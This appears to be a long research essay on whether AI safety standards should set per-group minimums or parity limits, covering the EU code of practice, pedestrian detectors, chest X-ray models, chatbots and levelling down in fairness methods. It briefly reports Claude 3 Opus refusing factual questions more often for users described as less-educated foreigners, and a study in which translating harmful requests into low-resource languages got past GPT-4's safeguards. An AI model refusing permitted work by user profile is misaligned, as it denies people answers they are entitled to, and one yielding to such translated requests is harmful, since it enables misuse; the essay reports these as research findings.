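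The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models faced more open opposition. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. The Act's definition of *systemic risk* includes harm to fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a campaign group, complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's introductory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination, but the draft's main list of risks did not. The draft instead put discrimination on a second list of risks that developers could choose to consider, which is quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups objected that this departed from the international consensus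 in the first International AI Safety Report, which had recognized risks to fundamental rights. That argument is weaker now that the report's second edition has narrowed its scope.

The final text, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must always assess these four. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is one of the examples they have to consider, and the Code lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can lead to a systemic risk.

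The code therefore doesn't exclude bias, but a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much discrimination isn't. A recruitment tool built on an old, cheap model can reject women unfairly just as easily as one built on the latest model. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that the obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They were writing rules for the dangers specific to those companies' models, which doesn't imply that discrimination can't be a safety problem.

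Developers are still working with the code. In July 2026, they discussed its safety chapter with the EU's AI Office, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

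Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't think a broader definition would make researchers neglect catastrophes. Funders could compare projects by how much harm each was likely to prevent. Work on catastrophic risk would lose its automatic priority, but it would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it often wouldn't, but they don't offer estimates, and it would be very hard to estimate how much harm, for example, a test for bioweapons knowledge prevents. A small institute might reasonably specialise instead of trying to make such estimates every year, provided that somebody else has the staff and the authority to deal with bias.

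This objection applies mainly to the few bodies that study frontier models, not to most product standards. Engineers who add a test with child-sized dummies to a standard for pedestrian detectors aren't taking time away from bioweapons research. Where the objection does apply, it counts equally against minimums and parity, since both take time to test.

### Testing a model that has no fixed use

A pedestrian detector has one job, so a regulator can test how well it does that job for each group. A general-purpose model might do many jobs, from drafting letters to advising parents about medicine, and the same error can matter far more in one setting than in another. If speech recognition makes more mistakes with one group's dialect, video captions may be annoying to read, but in a courtroom the mistakes could go into the official record.

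In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues oppose fairness requirements that ignore context, such as a four-fifths rule for a model's selection rates. They add that researchers don't yet understand well how bias in a model affects people who use products built on it. They want the companies that supply models to disclose who receives them and how development decisions affect fairness. Companies that build products with the models are closer to the users, so they would share information about those users and evaluate the products where people use them.

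This is a reason not to set parity limits for the model itself, but it doesn't separate fairness from safety. Raman and colleagues point out that safety also depends on how people use a model. A chatbot with no specified use has no injury rate, either for one group or overall, so nobody could test an overall limit on harm either.

People who evaluate models for catastrophic risk avoid this problem by specifying a use. The EU code requires developers to develop scenarios in which a risk could occur, such as an attacker using the model to find weaknesses in a power grid, and to consider them when testing the model. An evaluator can also specify a use for a subgroup, by testing how a chatbot answers parents' questions about doses of common medicines.

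Once the use is specified, a minimum for each group is easier to test than parity. Suppose 2 in 1,000 of the chatbot's answers about adults are dangerous and 6 in 1,000 of its answers about children are. If the limit is 5 in 1,000 for each group, the chatbot fails, and the developer knows what to improve. To enforce parity, the evaluator would also have to show that the two sets of questions were equally difficult. They may not be, because a child's dose often depends on weight and an adult's usually doesn't. But even if that explained part of the difference, parents would still be getting dangerous advice more often than the standard allows.

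## Do good overall scores hide danger to particular groups?

The detector and the chatbot in the earlier examples are invented, so their gaps could be any size. In real systems, researchers have often found that an acceptable average hides much worse results for some group. Far fewer studies show that the group suffered more harm.

### Children and pedestrian detectors

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs from four public collections. Two people labelled each pedestrian's apparent age and sex, and a third settled disagreements. One collection already had skin-tone labels. The researchers left out people who were mostly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall, so the detectors were tested on the easier cases.

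On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The gap barely affects the overall score because only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. The combined miss rate works out at about 24.3%, and it would have been only 26% if the detectors had missed every child.

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, the first version of the study, appeared in August 2023 and reported a skin-tone gap of 7.52 points and an age gap of 19.67 points. Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the skin-tone gap. Each missed 38.8% of darker-skinned people, but only 8.1% and 10.8% of lighter-skinned people. The gap averaged about a quarter of a point across the other six detectors.

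In the later version, the average skin-tone gap is 0.44 points, and the detectors miss lighter-skinned people slightly more often. The claim that self-driving cars are worse at detecting darker-skinned people spread in 2023, based on a result that the researchers no longer report. The claim may still be true of some detectors. Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern found a gap in 2019, but they used photographs from the same collection, in which Li and colleagues had labels for only 789 darker-skinned people.

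The evidence for the age gap is much stronger. In the first version, all eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults in all four collections, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons. The table shows that version's figures for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Children's miss rate ÷ adults' |
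|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 6.9% | 28.3% | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| YOLOX | 26.9% | 53.0% | 26.1 | 2.0 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

Faster R-CNN was the best of the eight for adults and also the best for children. A regulator who looked only at the overall score would therefore have picked the detector that served children best, which is a point in favour of the overall test. The same regulator wouldn't have learned that this detector was four times as likely to miss a child as an adult. (Its low miss rates may also have come at the cost of more false alarms, which the researchers couldn't count reliably because their labels left out some real pedestrians.)

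Both versions report that the age gap widens at night, from 22.45 to 25.48 points in the later one. This evidence is weak because the night photographs contained only about 70 children, judging by the percentages in the first version. Each detector's miss rate for those children is therefore uncertain by roughly 11 points either way.

### From photographs to cars

These research detectors judged single photographs and had not been installed in cars. A car takes many pictures a second, and many robotaxis also use lidar, which measures distance with laser light and works in the dark. If a car took five images of a pedestrian, each with an independent chance of detection, then at the average miss rates above it would miss 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults in all five. The danger would be much smaller than the single-photograph figures suggest, but the ratio between children's and adults'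 miss rates would grow from about 2 to about 20. Real images aren't independent, since a child standing in shadow is still in shadow a tenth of a second later, so the true figures are probably somewhere between the single-photograph and five-image results.

The harm from missing a person also depends on where that person is. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing somebody in a distant crowd is less serious than missing somebody directly in front of the car. A gap that came mostly from faraway children on the pavement would do little harm. But some gaps affect people in the car's path. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that detectors more often miss people seen from the side, which is how a driver sees most people crossing the road. A standard that set limits only for age, sex and skin tone would not cover this gap.

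Tests of vehicles on sale give better evidence of danger. In October 2026, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups. Its pedestrian test uses adult and child dummies, by day and by night, and combines the results into a single grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The Ford F-350 and Ram 3500 both earned "acceptable", but they were among several vehicles that had more trouble avoiding the child dummy in daylight than the adult dummy at night. Sometimes the system detected the child dummy from a distance but stopped detecting it as the vehicle came closer. IIHS suspects that the vehicle's tall front end hid the short dummy from sensors mounted near the rear-view mirror.

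Here, an acceptable overall grade clearly hid a weakness with children in products that people can buy. The problem doesn't affect every vehicle, since two electric delivery vans earned "good" in the same test. The systems also back up a human driver, so a failure to brake doesn't always lead to a collision.

In January 2025, IIHS found a weakness affecting another group, road workers, whom Koopman and Widen had named as a group to check. It tested three ordinary cars at night with an adult dummy in different clothes. Two of the cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, and reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing didn't help them detect it. Testing only with street clothes would have missed the problem.

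Waymo's good overall record, as Teoh and colleagues measured it, doesn't show how safe its robotaxis are for children. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 over illegal passing of stopped school buses. Waymo had already recalled its software to fix the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator said most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

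The fix may still have helped despite that timing, because the fleet has kept growing and now encounters more school buses. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so a count of crashes would miss the problem, even though the law on stopped buses exists to protect children crossing the road.

### Hidden groups in medical images

The first section's example of men with a high body mass index, whose illness a model nearly always missed, comes from *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. The researchers used 223,228 chest X-rays to train and test the model, which recognises an enlarged heart. It was right on 87% of the 22,281 test images. When patients were grouped by recorded traits such as sex, age, race and other illnesses, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups without using those records.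 Across these groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, and the detection rate from 10% to 98%.

The wider range is less alarming than it looks, because the algorithm formed its groups partly from the model's own predictions. If patients were split only by whether the model flagged them, the detection rate would be 100% in the flagged group and zero in the other, whoever the patients were. The study's least accurate group is close to that flagged group, because the model flagged nearly everyone in it. The model therefore found 98% of the enlarged hearts in the group but correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy patients.

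A fairer comparison uses the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, because this doesn't depend on the cut-off. That chance was 86% overall, and only that one group, at 67%, differed significantly from the rest. The method is still useful for finding patients whose images deserve a second look from a doctor, but its results are weaker evidence that large groups of patients are in hidden danger.

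In the ordinary comparison by race, the model was right for 83% of Black patients and 87% of white patients, so a limit on accuracy would identify Black patients as the badly served group. But the model missed 40% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and 57% among white patients, so white patients were worse off if a missed diagnosis is the main danger. False alarms were more common for Black patients, affecting 11% of those who were healthy, compared with 6% of healthy white patients.

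Gaps can reverse when the task changes. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained to pick out healthy chest X-rays wrongly cleared ill patients more often if they were Black, female or poor. Neither result can replace a test of the product a hospital wants to buy.

Neither study measured harm to patients. The model for detecting enlarged hearts was a research model, and it missed 53% of cases overall at the study's cut-off. That miss rate would be a serious fault in a product even if it were the same for every group.

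People outside the manufacturers can't easily tell whether authorised devices have similar gaps. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public documents for 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, fewer than 1% gave any information about their social or economic position, and about 18% gave their ages. Documents that described the participants did not necessarily report how well the device worked for each group. Some manufacturers may have checked this privately and found no problems, but a hospital couldn't tell from the documents which ones had checked.

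### Chatbots and vulnerable users

The same chatbot answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Advice to skip meals is harmless to most healthy adults but not to someone with an eating disorder or someone who takes insulin. If testers score the answer without considering who asked, they will miss this difference.

Manon Kempermann and colleagues tested this in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025). They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for invented users with different levels of vulnerability. Evaluators who didn't know the users' circumstances rated the answers for highly vulnerable users 5 out of 7 (safe), while those who did know rated the same answers 3 out of 7 (somewhat unsafe). Adding details to the prompts that people said they would mention to a chatbot did not significantly improve the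 ratings.

The study was small and exploratory, and newer models may ask more questions before giving advice. The users were also imaginary, so the ratings are judgements of risk rather than observations of harm. But the result matters for what a standard should require, because two laboratories could grade identical answers and disagree about whether the chatbot passed if only one told its evaluators about the user.

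Chatbots can also treat people differently based on personal details in the prompt. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara put short invented biographies before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The correct answers were the same either way, so the biography was no good reason to refuse. However, the models tested are now old, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way.

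Researchers have found gaps between languages too. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests for GPT-4. Fewer than 1% got a harmful answer in English, but 79% did when an attacker could try several languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. This is a serious safety failure, but anyone with translation software could exploit it and the victims could live anywhere, so the danger isn't mainly to Zulu speakers. A Zulu speaker who asks about medicine faces a separate risk, which a test of harmful requests doesn't measure.

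Singapore's government AI institute later led a joint test with other governments' institutes. They tested two open-weight models (which anyone can download) in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI graders, judged against human reviewers, also varied with both, so part of an apparent gap between languages can come from the grading.

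Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked for a verdict on the writer in an imaginary trial. The texts contained no evidence about the crime. The models convicted 69% of the writers who used African American English and 62% of the others. Real courts don't reach verdicts this way, but the result is evidence of a bias that could do harm in other uses, such as screening job applicants.

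More recently, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested whether language models would have a car give way to pedestrians who differ in skin tone, disability and other traits. Qwen-2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, gave way to 7% of pedestrians with the fairest skin and to none with dark skin. Across the image models, the typical rate was between 1% and 30%. The skin-tone bias is disturbing, but a car that does not give way to 93% of pedestrians in the group it treats best would fail any overall test, even without a subgroup check.

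### One in a hundred, among a billion users

Some dangerous situations are so rare that an overall score can hardly register them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, the same share of them are in this position, and it gives a dangerous reply to one in every hundred of them:

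1,000,000,000 × 0.15% × 1% = 15,000 people a week

If the chatbot never failed anyone else, it would be safe for 99.9985% of its users. If its failure rate with suicidal users then rose tenfold, it would endanger 150,000 people a week but still be safe for 99.985% of users. No plausible overall pass mark would distinguish the two versions, but a separate test for suicidal users easily would.

The 1% is an assumption, so the 15,000 is not an estimate of real cases. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of its test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But the company chose hard conversations for that test, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, and not every departure from the intended behaviour is dangerous.

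The problem is measuring harm as a percentage of all users. The calculation is not an argument against minimising total harm, since 15,000 people a week is a large total.

### Where researchers found little or no gap

The systems in several of these studies performed about equally well for some of the groups compared. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, the pedestrian detectors missed 20.15% of men and 20.03% of women in daylight. The X-ray model detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women.

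*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, tested whether ChatGPT's answers differed depending on the user's name. The overall quality of the answers did not differ with the sex or race associated with the name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about one case in 1,000, and in up to about one in 100 for some tasks with older models. OpenAI was testing its own product and used a language model to compare the answers, but the study used a very large number of real requests.

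Other gaps have narrowed after researchers published them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2019) retested the three commercial gender classifiers from *Gender Shades*. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that publishing results by group pushed the first three companies to improve, although Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates are unknown.

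The small gaps involve traits that have little effect on the task. A man and a woman on a sunny street are about equally easy to see, and a user's name seldom changes the right answer. Large gaps tend to appear when a trait makes the task harder, as a child's height does, or changes which answer is safe, as an illness does. Scarce training data can also produce a gap, which developers can often close by collecting more. More photographs will not remove the difficulty caused by a child's height, but the two vans with good ratings suggest that better design can solve much of the problem.

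This pattern is only a rough guide. By the same reasoning, a user's education shouldn't affect the answer to a factual question, yet Claude 3 Opus refused some users three times as often as others. A committee could use the pattern to decide which groups to test first, but shouldn't use it to excuse a developer from testing the rest.

### Unequal error and actual harm

A model's error harms someone only if other things also go wrong. For a car's detector to cause an injury by missing a child, it must keep missing the child, nothing else must stop the car, and the child must be in its path. When a model misreads an X-ray, the patient is harmed if the doctor accepts the reading and the delay makes the illness worse. Most of the studies here measure only the model's errors.

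The evidence of unequal error in pedestrian detection is strong for children, because it comes from eight detectors and four collections of photographs as well as from vehicles on sale. It is weak for skin tone. The evidence for chatbots and vulnerable users is moderate, because the studies are small or the models are old.

There is much less evidence of harm. No study here shows that automated vehicles injure children more often than human drivers do, or that patients in one of the X-ray model's groups became sicker. Several families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, for example, sued OpenAI in August 2025. These cases don't show whether teenagers are at greater risk than adults or how often a chatbot contributes to a death. The link from error to harm is better documented for some other products. Face recognition errors have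 led police to arrest the wrong person, and pulse oximeters more often miss dangerously low oxygen in Black patients.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few people have collected the records that could reveal such harm. A regulator who waits for proof of injury before testing whether a product is safe for children may wait a long time. In the October 2026 vehicle tests, a child-sized dummy was enough to reveal the weakness.

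## Does requiring equality help the worst-served group?

Version 3 of the detector narrows the gap between the groups from 20 points to 3, but only by levelling down, so a parity limit set to protect group B would not have helped it. Nobody would build Version 3 on purpose, but some standard methods for making AI models fairer produce similar results.

### How a penalty on the gap can backfire

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how bad its answers are. A common way to make a model fairer is to add a penalty for the gap between groups:

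training loss = ordinary loss + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the gap counts. For the detector, suppose the ordinary loss is the overall miss rate and the gap is in percentage points. The total loss is then 5.0 + 20λ for Version 1 and 20.3 + 3λ for Version 3, so Version 3 has the lower total loss when λ is above 0.9.

A model can narrow the gap by one point in two ways. It can detect 1% more of group B, which also cuts the overall miss rate by 0.1 points, so this is always worth doing if the model can learn how. Or it can detect 1% less of group A, which raises the overall miss rate by 0.9 points, so this lowers the loss only when λ is above 0.9. The first way may require pictures of B that the developer doesn't have, but any model can get worse at detecting A.

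If training could reach all four versions, Version 3 would never have the lowest loss, because Version 4 has both fewer misses and a smaller gap. So if training produces a model that levels down as badly as Version 3, either no better model was possible or training failed to find one.

The effect of requiring equality also depends on the model's size. A small model may have to apply nearly the same rule to everyone, so a rule that suits B better suits A worse, but B does gain something. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) describe a different problem with large image models in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. These models fit their training pictures almost perfectly, so the penalty has hardly any gap to correct during training. The gap appears on new pictures, because the model has learned less about B that carries over to them. A penalty can't supply that missing knowledge, but it can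 still shrink the gap by making the model worse in general, since a model that guesses at random is equally bad for everyone.

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the information a system receives determines what kind of trade-off between fairness and accuracy is possible. In the detector example, even Version 4, the best of the four for group B, detects 88% of B and 90% of A. If engineers can't do better for B, they can make the rates exactly equal only by lowering A's to 88%, which would miss 180 more people without helping anyone.

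### Equality by default

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that the problem starts with how researchers define fairness. If the gap between groups is the only measure, a model that helps the worse-served group can get the same score as one that harms the better-served group. By using this measure, researchers adopt what the paper calls "strict egalitarianism by default", the view that only equality matters, although few of them would defend it.

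In their main example, an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first flags more Black patients as high risk, until flagging more would cause too many false alarms. The developer can then close the remaining gap only by relabeling some white patients from high risk to low risk, which helps nobody, as in the earlier example of telling sick men that they are well.

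The most accurate way to equalise detection rates is usually to help one group a little and harm the other a little. Suppose a model detects a smaller share of cancers in Black patients than in white patients, and the two groups have the same number of cancers. Telling a white patient with a 52% chance of cancer that the risk is low, instead of high, raises the chance of an error from 48% to 52%. Telling a Black patient with a 30% chance that the risk is high, instead of low, raises it from 30% to 70%. The first change reduces accuracy by a tenth as much and, on average, narrows the gap in detection rates by more.

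In this ordinary kind of levelling down, the worse-served group does gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that the other group's loss contributes nothing to that gain. They ran the introductory examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both improved results for the worse-served group while worsening them for the better-served group. The usual reports give only the size of the gap, so a developer might not notice that one group's results had worsened.

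They accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. A college with a fixed sports budget may have to spend less on men's teams to spend more on women's. But finding one patient's cancer doesn't make it harder to find another's. They also suggest that making a product worse for its best-served customers could push a company to fix it for everyone else. This is probably the best defence of a parity limit, but it works only if the company can fix the product.

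Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, the machine-learning version of a group minimum. Each group's detection rate, precision (the share of positive results that are correct) or selection rate must meet a set minimum. The developer tries different decision thresholds for each group and discards any combination that is worse than another on both accuracy and the minimum rate across groups.

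They tested this on census data, using a model that predicts who has a high income and selects men more often than women. Under demographic parity, the selection rate for men fell as the rate for women rose. Under a rising minimum, the rate for women rose to meet the rate for men, and then both rose together. Reaching the same gap with a rising minimum usually reduced accuracy more than demographic parity did. These results are from the training data because results on new data were noisier.

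A minimum detection rate also has a loophole, because a system can meet it by flagging everybody. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept more false alarms for disadvantaged groups if someone pays for the follow-up scans.

### What the experiments found

Zietlow and colleagues measured levelling down in models that recognise features such as glasses or a smile in photographs of celebrities. They compared people labelled male with everyone else. The table shows the average results for 13 features before and after four fairness methods.

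| Method | Detection rate, better-served group | Detection rate, worse-served group | Gap in points | Accuracy in the less accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 73.9% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 52.3% | 12.5 → 3.8 | 90.1% → 87.9% |
| FairMixup (training on blends of the two groups) | 80.9% → 47.9% | 72.9% → 44.3% | 8.0 → 3.6 | 91.4% → 86.4% |
| Giving some examples more weight | 72.3% → 67.4% | 57.1% → 59.7% | 15.2 → 7.7 | 89.5% → 89.1% |
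| A separate classifier for each group | 72.3% → 75.6% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 15.2 → 9.6 | 89.5% → 88.9% |

The first two methods narrowed the gap by making detection much worse for everyone. The worse-served group lost 9 points under the penalty and almost 29 under FairMixup, so a regulator who looked only at the gap would have approved a serious decline.

Zietlow and colleagues also count the other two methods as failures, because accuracy fell in both groups. But both methods detected more true cases in the worse-served group, and separate classifiers did so in both groups. If a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as when detecting cancer or pedestrians, these methods may have helped. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the first two methods but weaker evidence against fairness methods in general.

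Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found the same pattern in medicine. They tested nine training methods on two American collections of chest X-rays. For three methods that penalise unequal errors, they gradually strengthened the penalty. The gaps in error rates between ethnic groups eventually disappeared, but no group's results improved on any measure, and the models became much worse at telling healthy patients from ill ones.

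A larger study limits that conclusion. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston. With ordinary training, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some fairness methods closed this gap while ranking ill patients above healthy ones about as well as before. Levelling down can therefore be avoided, at least for some diseases and when there are many models to choose from. But on some tasks, such as recognising healthy X-rays, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, so the same score meant different things for different groups.

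### Do the gains survive at a new hospital?

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other places, including California, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well overall in Boston usually performed well elsewhere, but the same wasn't true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait they examined, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

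A model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate there. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A certificate of equal error rates, though accurate at Stanford, would have been misleading in Boston. A minimum standard for each group could fail in the same way, because the model became worse for both sexes.

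The models that did best on new data tended to be those whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, sex and race. That suggested removing such information might help, but newer evidence makes this less promising. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* examined nine large pretrained models. Removing information about three patient characteristics together lowered the chance of ranking an ill patient above a healthy one by 2.6 percentage points, without detectably narrowing the gaps by sex or age. Both results could be right, because this study removed the information after training, while Yang and colleagues removed it during training.

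Adding information may work better. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* describes a model that distinguishes two kinds of heart failure. Training on altered copies of the X-rays and adding facts about each patient, such as other illnesses, improved its overall results and narrowed the gaps between groups. But the patients were all inpatients with fluid on the lungs, and according to the study, the model still needs testing at other hospitals.

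### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also aim directly at the group with the most errors. The *minimax* objective is:

choose the model that minimises the largest of (error rate in A, error rate in B, ...)

Like Rawls's rule, minimax selects Version 4 of the detector and disregards Version 3's small gap. Making a minimax model worse for the other groups can equalize its results, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but this doesn't help the worst-served group.

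*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows the same contrast in a mathematical model of decisions to accept or reject people. In that model, putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but putting more weight on equality can lower the advantaged group's.

GroupDRO, a popular training method, approximates minimax by changing how much each group counts. After each batch of examples, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose groups A and B start with equal weights, η is 1, and the loss is 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. B's weight rises to 65% after one batch and, if the losses stay the same, to 77% after two. Once B's loss falls below A's, B's weight begins to fall.

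This does little if the model already fits the training data almost perfectly, because both losses are then close to zero. Zietlow and colleagues instead used separate test pictures to find the worst-served group, and generated more training pictures for it. They divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether the feature was present. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, or about 160 more errors in every 10,000 answers. The gap in detection between the sexes also shrank from 22 points to 12, although the method didn't target it.

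When there were only two groups, generating extra pictures for both slightly improved overall accuracy and accuracy in the worse-served group. This suggests that when the main problem is too little data, more data can help every group at once.

The X-ray results were less encouraging. None of the three worst-group methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, including GroupDRO, did better than training the model on equal numbers of patients from each group. Bad labels may be part of the reason. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that software had labelled as showing nothing wrong, and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Giving those patients more weight in training would also give more weight to wrong labels.

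### Is there a trade-off between fairness and accuracy?

Most of these experiments treat the labels as the truth. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy often comes from this mistake. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only rearrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a fairness rule can make a model better at predicting reoffending even as it gets worse at predicting rearrest.

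In the earlier example of underdiagnosed women, 200 of the 1,000 women were sick, but the records showed only 100 of them as sick. A test that missed the other 100 matched the records perfectly. A test that found all 200 would score only 90% against those records, because the 100 undiagnosed women would count as false positives. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness was a real case of the same problem.

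Cofone accepts that a trade-off can exist when the definition of fairness doesn't already require accuracy, the label closely tracks what the developer wants to predict, and the label isn't biased. For example, equalising loan approvals could lead to more defaults if the lender's data predict repayment well.

The second and third conditions usually hold for a pedestrian detector, because a video shows whether somebody was there. The first condition is less convincing. Cofone says that equalised odds can't conflict with accuracy because it already incorporates accuracy, but it only requires error rates to be equal, not low. A system that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it, and the gap penalty in the celebrity photographs moved towards equality by making detection worse. Cofone's argument about labels is much stronger, and it supports checking the labels before deciding that fairness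 reduces accuracy too much.

He also cites research showing that developers can often find several models that have nearly the same overall accuracy but differ in their error rates for particular groups. A developer who has trained only one model therefore doesn't know whether narrowing the gap between groups would reduce overall accuracy.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a mathematical reason to expect fairness and accuracy to improve together. They consider models whose scores are right on average across the whole population and show that

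miscalibration within groups + imbalance of errors between groups = mean squared error × a factor that depends on base rates

Both terms on the left are weighted sums. For a given population, halving the mean squared error halves the total. A developer who equalises errors without making the model more accurate therefore makes calibration less fair. But when base rates are equal, the factor is zero, and imbalances in opposite directions can cancel. In Hedden's two rooms, the total is zero even though one room has twice as many errors. The identity gives developers a good reason to improve accuracy, but a regulator would still have to look at each group's errors.

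### Does adding a minimum solve the problem?

A regulator could combine parity with an overall minimum, as American draft guidance on pulse oximeters does. In the detector example, requiring both 93% detection overall and a gap of at most 5 points rules out all four versions, so the developer has to find a better detector.

The combination limits levelling down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a new detector finds 98% of A and 90% of B, for an overall rate of 97.2% and a gap of 8 points. The developer could pass by lowering A's rate to 95%, which narrows the gap to 5 points. The overall rate would still be 94.5%, but the detector would miss 270 more people in A without finding any more in B. Requiring at least 85% for each group wouldn't prevent this either. Developers have more room to make a product worse when it is further above the minimum.

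Meta's advertising system shows that levelling down can happen outside the laboratory. In a legal settlement, Meta agreed to reduce differences in which groups saw certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the system reduced the differences it measured, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs. The settlement had no rule against showing fewer ads in total, although earlier simulations suggested that such a rule would have prevented this kind of levelling down.

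*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter rule: groups must fare equally well, and none may fare worse than it would without the fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down. If Version 1 is what the developer would otherwise have sold, a new version must find at least 97% of A and, with a 5-point limit on the gap, at least 92% of B. But the rule also excludes Version 2 because it is worse for A, even though it is better for B. When the worse-served group can gain only if the better-served group loses, the rule protects the better-served group.

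Some methods try to avoid this trade-off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes one in which the model passes some cases to a person to decide. That could work for X-rays if the hospital has enough radiologists, but there is no time to consult a person when a self-driving car approaches a crossing.

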